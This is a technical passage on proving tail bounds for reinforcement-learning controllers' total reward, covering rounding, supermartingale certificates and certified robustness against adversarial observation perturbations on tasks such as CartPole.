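If all rewards are fractions, we can multiply them and the threshold by a common denominator to make them integers, as Hahn and Hartmanns do. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.25 become 2 and 5, and a threshold of 100 becomes 2,000. When rewards vary continuously, we have to round them. Rounding every reward down never raises the total, so any episode that falls short of the threshold still does after rounding, and the rounded model's tail probability is a valid upper bound on the real one.

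Rounding to multiples of δ changes the total by less than δ per step. With a limit of 500 steps and δ = 0.001, the total changes by less than 0.5, so the bound for threshold c is at most the true probability for c + 0.5. However, a threshold of 100 then takes 100,000 stages. Rounding too coarsely can make the bound useless. For example, if every step earns 0.9 and we round down to whole numbers, the rounded total is always 0.

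Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains*, avoid rounding by fitting a smooth curve. They calculate the first few moments of the total reward in a finite model, then search for a weighted mixture of Erlang distributions, a family of skewed bell curves, with nearly the same moments. They compared the fits with a million simulated runs of each of seven models, which had 13 to 2,899 states. The largest error in the fitted probability at any threshold ranged from 5 to 17 percentage points across the models. For an earlier histogram method, which works only for whole-number rewards, it ranged from 1 to 42 points on five of the models.

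The fit can be too low or too high, so it is an estimate and not a bound. Ji and colleagues prove that mixtures of this kind can come as close as desired to the true distribution, but they don't bound the error of a particular fit. Before fitting anything, their procedure tries Cantelli's inequality, which gives a certified bound. In their example, a drone uses 7.51 units of energy per flight on average, and the inequality proves that at least 68% of flights use 15 units or less. This is enough to verify a requirement of 65%, but not one of 80%, for which the procedure uses the fitted curve.

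### Discounted totals

Discounting makes the running total harder to track. If later rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, a remaining budget of c becomes (c − r)/γ after a reward r. Dividing by γ magnifies any rounding error at every step, and the budget can take infinitely many values.

Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (September 2026) compute the exact probability that the discounted total equals a given fraction t, for finite models with known probabilities and whole-number rewards. Their algorithm tracks the discounted total that the remaining rewards would have to reach. With γ = ½ and t = 2, for example, a run that starts with rewards of 1 and 2 has to collect exactly 0 from then on. They prove that the runs which hit t while passing through infinitely many such values together have probability 0. The algorithm therefore needs only a finite list of values, whose length depends on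 the largest reward and the denominators of γ and t.

Tracking the reward collected so far also solves a problem that arises when a run's discounted total can equal the threshold t exactly. We can bound the probability that the total is at most t by following each run for n steps and checking whether the remaining rewards could still change the answer. Suppose the failing controller's rewards are discounted with γ = ½ and t = 1.5. A run that fails at step 2 has a total of exactly 1.5, but the allowance for later rewards leaves it undecided however large n is, so a gap of 1.96 percentage points between the upper and lower bounds never closes. Bertrand and colleagues compute the probability of hitting t exactly and subtract it, after which the gap can be made as small as we want.

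Their threshold algorithm lists all possible runs of n steps, so it serves more as a proof that the probability is computable than as a practical tool. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, n must reach 917 before the later rewards can add no more than 0.01. With two possible outcomes per step, the algorithm would then have to list 2⁹¹⁷ runs.

### Chance constraints with unknown probabilities

In a second paper from September 2026, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) accept some rounding to get a usable recursion. They look for a controller with a high mean reward, subject to the chance constraint that its discounted cost exceeds a budget d with probability at most δ. This constraint can limit the probability of a low total reward if the cost of each step is defined as the highest possible reward minus the reward received.

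One way to track a discounted cost budget is to discount each cost instead of scaling up the budget, so a cost of 1 at step h uses up γʰ of the original budget. The state must then include the step number as well as the remaining budget. Rounding the starting budget down, rounding every discounted cost up, and reserving part of the budget for all costs after a final step H can only overstate the chance of going over budget.

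Lu and Yi treat the transition probabilities as unknown. For every state and action, they draw n sample moves and keep all the distributions that are plausible given those samples. Each step of the recursion uses the worst of these distributions. With high probability over the samples, the resulting upper bounds hold for every controller in the class at once, including one the learner picks after seeing the data. These are therefore confidence bounds, but the same recursion gives certified bounds if the true probabilities are known.

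The number of samples needed grows with the number of state–action pairs and, for the safety part, with 1/((1 − γ)ρ²), where ρ is the safety margin. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do much better. The proof assumes that each action has only a limited number of possible next states and that a solver is available for the remaining planning problem, though that solver may be slow.

They tested the method on a simulated power grid with 14 nodes and a battery, where line overloads had to stay within budget in at least 85% of runs. With 5,000 samples per state and action, it picked the best controller in all 60 trials. A competing method limited the mean cost to 15% of the budget, which guarantees the 85% requirement by Markov's inequality but is stricter than necessary. It returned no controller with up to 10,000 samples. Even with the true probabilities, its best solution earned slightly less,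 4.455 compared with 4.464.

The tables can become very large. The theorem on sample sizes uses a rounding width of at most (1 − γ)/128. For γ = 0.99 and a budget of 50, this gives about 640,000 budget levels and 1,407 steps, for a total of about 900 million entries for every state. The total rounding error is then at most about 0.11.

### Certificates for continuous states

We can't fill in a table when the states are continuous, but we can use the stochastic invariants from the last section instead. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) builds on the theorem behind these invariants: if a nonnegative function V never rises on average inside a region I and is at least 1 outside it, the probability of ever leaving I from s₀ is at most V(s₀).

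To prove this, we freeze V at its value when the process first leaves I. The frozen V has mean at most V(s₀) after n steps, and it is at least 1 in every run that has left I by then. By Markov's inequality, the probability of leaving I within n steps is therefore at most V(s₀). This holds for every n, so the probability of ever leaving I is also at most V(s₀). Like the exponential method, this method needs neither a step width nor a tail bound on the termination time.

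For a tail bound, the states are the pairs (s, y), and the pairs outside I are those where the episode has ended with y ≤ c. V must be at least 1 on those pairs, and V(s₀, 0) is then an upper bound on P(R ≤ c). The best choice is V(s, y) = F(s, c − y), the true probability that an episode continuing from (s, y) ends with a total reward of at most c. Its average stays the same from step to step, so the theorem itself does not loosen the bound.

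Two of the earlier methods turn out to be special cases. The exponential method amounts to choosing V(s, y) = exp(θ(c − y))·g(s), and Cantelli's inequality to choosing a function that is quadratic in y. For the failing controller and c = 10:

| How V depends on the running total y | Bound on P(R ≤ 10) |
|---|---|
| Quadratic (Cantelli) | 60.5% |
| Exponential | 43.0% |
| Unrestricted | 18.3% |

The two older methods avoid a search over y by fixing the shape in advance, but this makes their bounds looser. A neural network that takes both s and y as inputs could come much closer to the true probability, which at the end of an episode drops from 1 to 0 just above the threshold. If rewards are whole numbers, the network doesn't need a sudden jump, because no episode has a total strictly between 10 and 11 and V can fall gradually there.

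### Proving that the controller reaches the threshold

Avoiding the bad pairs isn't always enough. If some steps earn nothing, a controller could run forever without failing or collecting more than c. To rule this out, the proof has to show that the system reaches a target, here a total above c, before it reaches a bad pair. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a certificate for such problems. Badings and colleagues later took the logarithm of this kind of certificate to make it less steep. As in their work, a nonnegative function V is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe region, where p is the success probability to prove. V also has to fall by at least some ε > 0 on average, but only at states that are outside the target and have V at most 1/(1 − p).

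For p = 95%, V has to grow twentyfold before the system can become unsafe, and a nonnegative supermartingale does that with probability at most 5%. The constant fall ε rules out runs that stay safe but never reach the target, so the system reaches the target with probability at least 95%. If the controller earns at least 1 per step, ε can be 0, because every episode either ends or collects more than c in reward within c + 1 steps.

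Žikelić and colleagues trained V and the controller together as neural networks and checked V on a grid. They certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for steering around obstacles. For comparison, they first proved that the system reaches the target, then used the resulting function to work out how safe the system is. This approach gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

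When the method searched only for V and kept a briefly trained controller fixed, it ran out of time on all three tasks. When the controller could change as well, the method succeeded on two of them. Some of the fixed controllers may have been unsafe, in which case no proof existed. Still, the result suggests that certifying a controller exactly as delivered may be difficult.

Two papers from 2025 extend such certificates to a much wider range of requirements. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy treat every property that does not change when we add or remove a finite number of steps at the start of a run. They prove that for any such property, some stochastic invariant gives a bound as close to the true probability as desired, and an exact one if the system is finite. A limit on the total reward, such as "the total is at most c", fits this class only when y is part of the state, because otherwise removing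 steps removes their reward. With y in the state, a good episode is one that stays forever in a terminal state with y above c, which does not depend on the first steps of the run.

One of their examples is a gambler who starts with 10 and in each game wins 1 with probability 0.51 or loses 1 otherwise. The true probability of ever going broke is 67.0%. To prove a lower bound, they pair an invariant with a ranking function. The invariant bounds the probability of reaching 50 before going broke at 38%. The ranking function 50 − x, where x is the current fortune, falls by 0.02 per game on average, so the fortune can't stay between 1 and 49 forever. The gambler therefore goes broke with probability at least 62%. Replacing 50 with 100 raises this bound to 66.4%.

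*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) also adds a memory to the state. The memory is a finite-state machine that records how much of the requirement the run has met so far. If rewards are nonnegative integers, a running total is such a machine, with one state for each total up to c and one for all larger totals. Both papers search for polynomial certificates with general-purpose solvers, and Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on random walks. Neither search method applies directly to a neural controller with hundreds of neurons.

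### Boxes of states for CartPole and the pendulum

Bacci and Parker did handle neural controllers, using the boxes of states described earlier. In their work, the probability of failing within k steps follows the same recursion as F, with the number of steps left as the remaining budget. Each action has two possible outcomes, so a single starting state leads to at most 2⁷ = 128 runs over seven steps. A computer could list these, so the boxes are needed only to cover a whole region of starting states together.

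To determine which action the network picks in a box of states, the method adds an output layer that is negative exactly where the network chooses a given action. It then computes guaranteed bounds on this output over the whole box. If both bounds have the same sign, the network picks that action either everywhere in the box or nowhere in it. Otherwise, the method splits the box in half and repeats the check on each half. After each action, interval arithmetic gives a new box that contains all possible next states. If this box overlaps any failure state, the whole box counts as failed.

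On the pendulum, the first pass produced about 160,000 boxes for seven steps. Splitting the starting boxes with the worst results 50 times raised the count to 225,000 and took about 50 minutes in total. This splitting lowered the bounds in many regions and identified more regions where failure within seven steps is impossible. On CartPole, large parts of the starting region had a failure bound close to zero. Both results rely on each action having finitely many possible outcomes. Handling Gaussian sensor noise would require a further step that groups the errors into cells.

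The boxes also tend to get looser over time. Each new box includes some states that the system can't reach, and the next step carries these states forward. The bound stays valid, but over a long horizon more and more boxes touch a failure state unless the method keeps splitting them.

### When the extra dimension is worth it

Adding the running total to the state takes little extra computation when rewards are whole numbers and the threshold is low. It helps most when failure is sudden, as with the failing controller. For a finite model with a few thousand states and a threshold in the hundreds, there is little reason to use an inequality.

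The choice is harder for neural controllers with continuous states. The exponential method needs one function of s for each θ, while tracking needs a function of both s and y. On CartPole with c = 100, tracking requires checking the condition in 100 layers, one for each running total. A verifier can process the layers one at a time, so memory doesn't have to grow, but it does up to 100 times as much work on the same grid.

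The same grid would probably be too coarse, however. With the single worst-case slack that Zhi and colleagues use, the lowest value of V has to drop from each layer to the next by at least the grid width times the steepness of V. V can start no higher than the bound we want to prove and can't go below 0, which limits the total drop. To show that the pole falls within 100 steps at most 5% of the time, the grid width would have to be 0.00011 or less in Gymnasium's units, 19 times finer than for a mean of 100 steps. In four dimensions, that requires about 130,000 times as many points per layer. Separate bounds for each cell would allow a coarser grid, as they would for reward martingales.

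## Bounds that hold against an adversary who alters the observations

A bound proved for random sensor errors gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the errors, as we saw with the failing controller at the start. For a reward martingale, we could require the one-step condition to hold for the worst possible error instead of on average. The resulting bound would be valid under attack but often too weak to be useful. For the failing controller, it guarantees a mean reward of only 1.

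A more useful guarantee needs a limit on the attacker and a controller that is harder to mislead. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, provide both. At each step t, their attacker adds a perturbation εₜ to the observation. It can depend on all earlier states, observations and actions, but the perturbations of a whole episode must stay within a budget B:

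√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

With a budget of 0.4, for example, an attacker could shift CartPole's observed pole angle by 0.4 radians (23°) at one step, or by 0.028 radians (1.6°) at each of 200 steps.

### Policy smoothing

The controller defends itself by adding its own Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every coordinate of every observation before it acts. The attacker has to choose εₜ without knowing the noise for that step. Suppose this smoothed policy collects more than c with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

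Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. A budget of σ lowers this to 1.33, which corresponds to a probability of 90.8%, and a budget of 2σ lowers it to 0.33, or 62.8%.

For the lower tail, if P(R ≤ c) is at most q without an attack, it is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ) with one:

| P(R ≤ c) without attack | B = σ/2 | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
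|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 13.8% | 46.4% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 37.2% | 75.0% |
| 10% | 21.7% | 38.9% | 76.4% | 95.7% |

The formula has no terms for the dynamics, the network or the number of steps, so it applies even if we can run the controller and environment but not inspect them.

The failing controller becomes a smoothed policy if we suppose that it fails at a step whenever its own noise plus the attacker's shift exceeds 2.05σ. Without an attack, it fails with probability 0.02 per step, and P(R ≤ 10) is still 18.3%. For an attack budget of σ, the certified bound on P(R ≤ 10) is 53.8%. The strongest attack on this controller spreads the budget evenly over the first ten steps and raises P(R ≤ 10) to 34.3%. The bound is higher because it has to cover every system with the same unattacked probability, including more fragile ones.

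### Why the bound covers attackers who react

For a single observation, the bound follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about telling two probability distributions apart. The noisy observation has a Gaussian distribution centred on the true value, and an attack moves the centre by at most B. By the lemma, among all events with probability p before the shift, the one whose probability falls most consists of all observations on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Only the position along the direction of the shift matters, which reduces the problem to one dimension and gives the formula above.

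An episode is harder to analyse than a single observation because the controller's actions reveal something about the noise it has already drawn, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. The noisy observations of the whole episode then don't follow a shifted Gaussian, so the single-observation result doesn't apply directly.

Kumar and colleagues solve this by simplifying the attacker in stages. They need to consider only deterministic attackers, because an attacker who randomizes can do no better than one who always makes the most damaging of the random choices. Letting the attacker use up any remaining budget can only lower the worst-case probability. If the last two perturbations have sizes a and b, and everything before them is held fixed, then for Gaussian noise the worst-case probability depends only on their total size √(a² + b²), so a single perturbation of that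 size can replace both. Repeating this replacement back to the start leaves one shift of size B in one coordinate of the first observation.

The worst case in this argument is taken over all systems, so it may not be the best attack on a particular controller. Using the whole budget at the first step raises the failing controller's P(R ≤ 10) to only 28.8%, compared with 34.3% when the budget is spread evenly.

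A one-step game shows that the bound is tight. The controller earns a reward only if its noisy observation is below a cutoff, which happens with probability p. An attacker who shifts the observation up by B lowers this probability to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). A better bound would therefore need more information about the system than p.

### Estimating the unattacked probability

Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester runs the smoothed policy without an attacker and computes the Clopper–Pearson bound on p described earlier. Putting this bound into the formula gives a confidence bound on the tail under attack, so the tester doesn't have to simulate any attacks.

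However, the formula magnifies the uncertainty in p. If none of 10,000 episodes is low, the upper limit on the unattacked tail is 0.03% at 95% confidence. Under attack, the limit rises to 0.75% for a budget of σ and 7.6% for 2σ. Proving a limit of 1% against a budget of 2σ would take about 400,000 episodes with none low.

Bounds at many thresholds combine into a bound on the mean. If rewards are never negative, the mean equals the area under the curve of P(R > x), so we can use the formula to lower the curve at every x and take the area under the lowered curve as a lower bound on the mean. For whole-number totals, the area is the sum of P(R ≥ 1), P(R ≥ 2) and so on. With a limit of 200 steps, the failing controller has a mean of 49.1 without an attack, and an attack budget of σ lowers the certified mean to about 18.

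In general, the probabilities in the sum must all be correct simultaneously, so Kumar and colleagues use the DKW band for some tasks. For CartPole they apply Clopper–Pearson at each of 200 steps and divide the 5% error allowance by 200, which gave slightly better certificates. They report only the mean, but their calculation also gives a tail bound under attack for every threshold.

### CartPole under attack

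Kumar and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on the 200-step version of CartPole, with noise during both training and use, and ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate. They plot the certified rewards without listing values, but we can work out the highest ones that this test allows. They belong to a controller that keeps the pole up for all 200 steps in all 10,000 episodes:

| Budget | Budget if σ = 0.4 | Highest certified mean | Lowest certified bound on P(R ≤ c), for any c from 1 to 199 |
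|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.4 | 197 | 1.6% |
| 2σ | 0.8 | 175 | 12.6% |
| 3σ | 1.2 | 112 | 44.2% |
| 4σ | 1.6 | 39 | 80.4% |

The certificates were high enough to be useful. At large budgets, the smoothed controller's certified mean reward, which holds for every possible attack within the budget, was higher than the average reward an undefended controller earned under one practical attack. This was true for controllers that saw only the current observation and for those that used the last five. The undefended five-observation controller was much easier to attack than the single-observation one, probably because its network had 20 inputs instead of four.

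A similar attack on the smoothed controllers did far less damage than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. An attacker can work out what the controller would do on average over its noise, but the controller acts on a single random draw.

Controllers can also be trained to have better certificates. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) does this by maximizing the certified radius, the largest attack for which a guarantee holds.

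### Percentiles and search trees in CROP

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits the attacker at each step instead of over the episode. If each perturbation is at most ε, the total over H steps is at most ε√H, so B = ε√H in the formula above.

Their percentile smoothing fixes a probability and looks for the threshold. Under attack, the p-th percentile of the total reward is at least the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

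p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

If ε√H equals σ, for example, the median under attack is at least the 15.9th percentile without an attack. The failing controller's median is 35 without an attack, and the bound guarantees that it is at least 9 under attack.

Wu and colleagues warn that their proof requires the noise to be known in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who react. Kumar and colleagues prove the same formula for any reacting attacker with a total budget of ε√H.

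The number of episodes limits the size of the attacks that percentile smoothing can certify against. With 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence, p′ must be at least 0.03%, because the sample may contain no episode with a reward below a lower percentile. For the median over 200 steps, ε can therefore be at most 0.24σ. Wu and colleagues used σ up to 0.1 on CartPole, so the largest perturbation they could certify against was about 0.024 per step.

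They also bound the mean using a limit on how fast it can change with the perturbations. This bound subtracts 0.80 times the range of possible totals for each σ of total budget. On 200-step CartPole, a perfect score in all 10,000 episodes gives a certified mean of 38 for a total budget of σ, compared with 197 from the thresholds. In their CartPole experiments, the percentile bound was also much tighter than this one.

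A third method in CROP computes a lower bound on the total reward under any attack. At each state, the controller averages the network's score for each action over 10,000 noise draws and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging makes the scores change slowly with the observation, so the method can calculate how large a perturbation must be to change the action. It then builds a tree of all the episodes an attacker could cause and uses the lowest total reward among them as the bound. The method requires a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state. For small attacks on CartPole, the bound equaled the reward under a simulated attack.

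The tree can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, and Wu and colleagues searched only ten steps on CartPole. Each state where the attacker could act also adds a 5% chance of error, so they put the overall confidence at 0.95ᴺ for N such states, which is only 60% for ten states. Dividing the error allowance among the states would fix this with little extra computation.

### Certifying the mean directly with ReCePS

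Mu and colleagues bound the mean reward without using thresholds. An attack changes the probabilities of the possible episodes, and the attack budget limits how far the new distribution can be from the old one, as measured by an f-divergence. Their method, ReCePS, finds the lowest mean reward among all distributions within that distance. This search over infinitely many unknowns is equivalent to a convex problem with two. They use 1,000 episodes to choose the two values and 10,000 fresh ones to compute a bound at 99% confidence. With other divergences, the method also covers attackers limited by the sum of the absolute changes or by the number of actions they can alter.

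They report tighter bounds than policy smoothing on CartPole as the budget grows, and a larger improvement on Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road. The gap between the methods narrowed as σ increased. On CartPole, their method took 0.016 seconds per budget, and policy smoothing took 0.039.

The improvement on CartPole is hard to explain in theory. In a one-step game where the reward falls as the noisy observation rises, a single shift of size B lowers P(R > x) to its bound at every x, so the mean falls to exactly the value the thresholds give. We can choose the reward to give this game any distribution of unattacked totals, so no valid method that uses only this distribution can certify a higher mean. Thresholds lose information if they are too far apart, as Mu and colleagues point out, but 200 thresholds cover every possible total on CartPole. Any real advantage there would have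 to come from how the two methods allow for sampling error.

Another possible explanation is that the software checks one condition of the convex problem only on totals in the sample. The condition must hold for every total the controller could earn, but the printed algorithm takes its totals from the sample. If the software does check the condition only on those totals, the certificate can be false. Suppose a controller scores 200 in 99.99% of episodes and 0 in the rest. About a third of the time, a sample of 11,000 episodes would contain no 0, and the method would certify a mean of 200 for every budget. But an attacker with a budget of 3σ might be able to raise the chance of scoring 0 to 23.6%, which would lower the mean to 153.

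### A certified exponential utility

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS from the mean to the exponential utility described earlier, which they write as

U = (1/β)·ln E[exp(βR)], with β below 0.

For β close to 0, U is roughly the mean minus |β|/2 times the variance, so it penalizes unpredictable rewards. The method computes a lower bound L on U that holds under any attack within the budget, with 99% confidence.

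Since U ≥ L means that E[exp(βR)] is at most exp(βL), Markov's inequality gives the same kind of tail bound as before, now under attack. For every c below L,

P(R ≤ c) ≤ exp(−|β|(L − c)).

For example, with β = −0.1 and L = 100, at most 1.8% of episodes have a cumulative reward of 60 or less under attack. Li and colleagues rescale the rewards and allow for discounting, so the threshold must be on the same scale as the certificate.

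If the episodes are available, applying the policy smoothing formula directly to P(R ≤ c) gives a tighter bound, apart from sampling error. For the failing controller and a budget of σ, the direct bound on P(R ≤ 10) is 53.8%, while the utility gives a bound of about 92% even with the best β and an exact L. The utility is more helpful when a buyer receives only L, without the episodes.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker alters only the first observation, which would exclude most real attacks. This assumption is unnecessary for a Euclidean budget, because the theorem of Kumar and colleagues bounds how much any attack can change the probability of any event. That bound also limits the divergence that Li and colleagues use.

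Their sampling routine applies the exponential after every step instead of once to the total, which looks like a misprint. With β = −0.5 and a reward of 1 per step, the routine as written would give every long episode a utility of about 1.5.

### Training for caution

Li and colleagues also tested whether cautious training leads to better certificates. They trained controllers to maximize the exponential utility for various values of β, then certified each one for both the mean and the utility. The β in training could differ from the β in the certificate.

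On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, cautious training generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large budgets. The bounds on the mean improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 in training, then fell at −0.8. CartPole showed similar trends with σ = 0.2. Li and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of values.

A machine-repair problem suggests why caution helps. The controller observes how worn a machine is and repairs it once the wear passes a threshold. Cautious training lowers this threshold, so a badly worn machine is well past it, and a small error in the observation is less likely to prevent the repair. With too much caution, the controller repairs nearly new machines, and the cost of these repairs lowers the certificate.

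Li and colleagues describe their work as the first to try to improve such certificates rather than only compute them, but *CAMP in the Odyssey* had already pursued the same goal in 2025.

### Choosing the noise and the budget

A larger σ reduces the harm an adversary can do with a fixed budget, but it also makes the controller's observations noisier. Suppose a controller scores low in 0.1% of unattacked episodes with σ = 1, and in 5% with σ = 2. For a budget of 1, the certified bound on the probability of a low score is 1.8% with the smaller σ and 12.6% with the larger. For a budget of 3, the bounds are 46.4% and 44.2%, so the larger σ is slightly better, though neither bound is very useful.

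Long episodes are difficult to certify because the budget covers the whole episode. An attacker who can shift every observation by 0.02 needs a budget of 0.28 for 200 steps and 0.45 for 500. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful certificates for a single round of the video game Pong, but not for a full game to 21 goals. Their bound must hold even for a system where one perturbation ruins all later rewards. In Pong, a perturbation mostly affects one round because each round starts almost afresh, but the bound cannot use this fact.

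The budget also adds up errors in different units. A perturbation of 0.1 could be 10 centimetres of cart position, if the position is in metres, or 5.7° of pole angle. A tester could match the budget to what an attacker could do to each sensor by rescaling the coordinates or using a different σ for each one.

All these observation certificates assume that the attacker leaves the dynamics alone. An attacker who pushes the cart or tampers with the motor can cause any loss without using any of the budget. The noise must also stay secret until the controller has used it. An attacker who can predict the random-number generator could cancel the noise, or add to it to push the observation over a decision boundary, and the bound would no longer hold.
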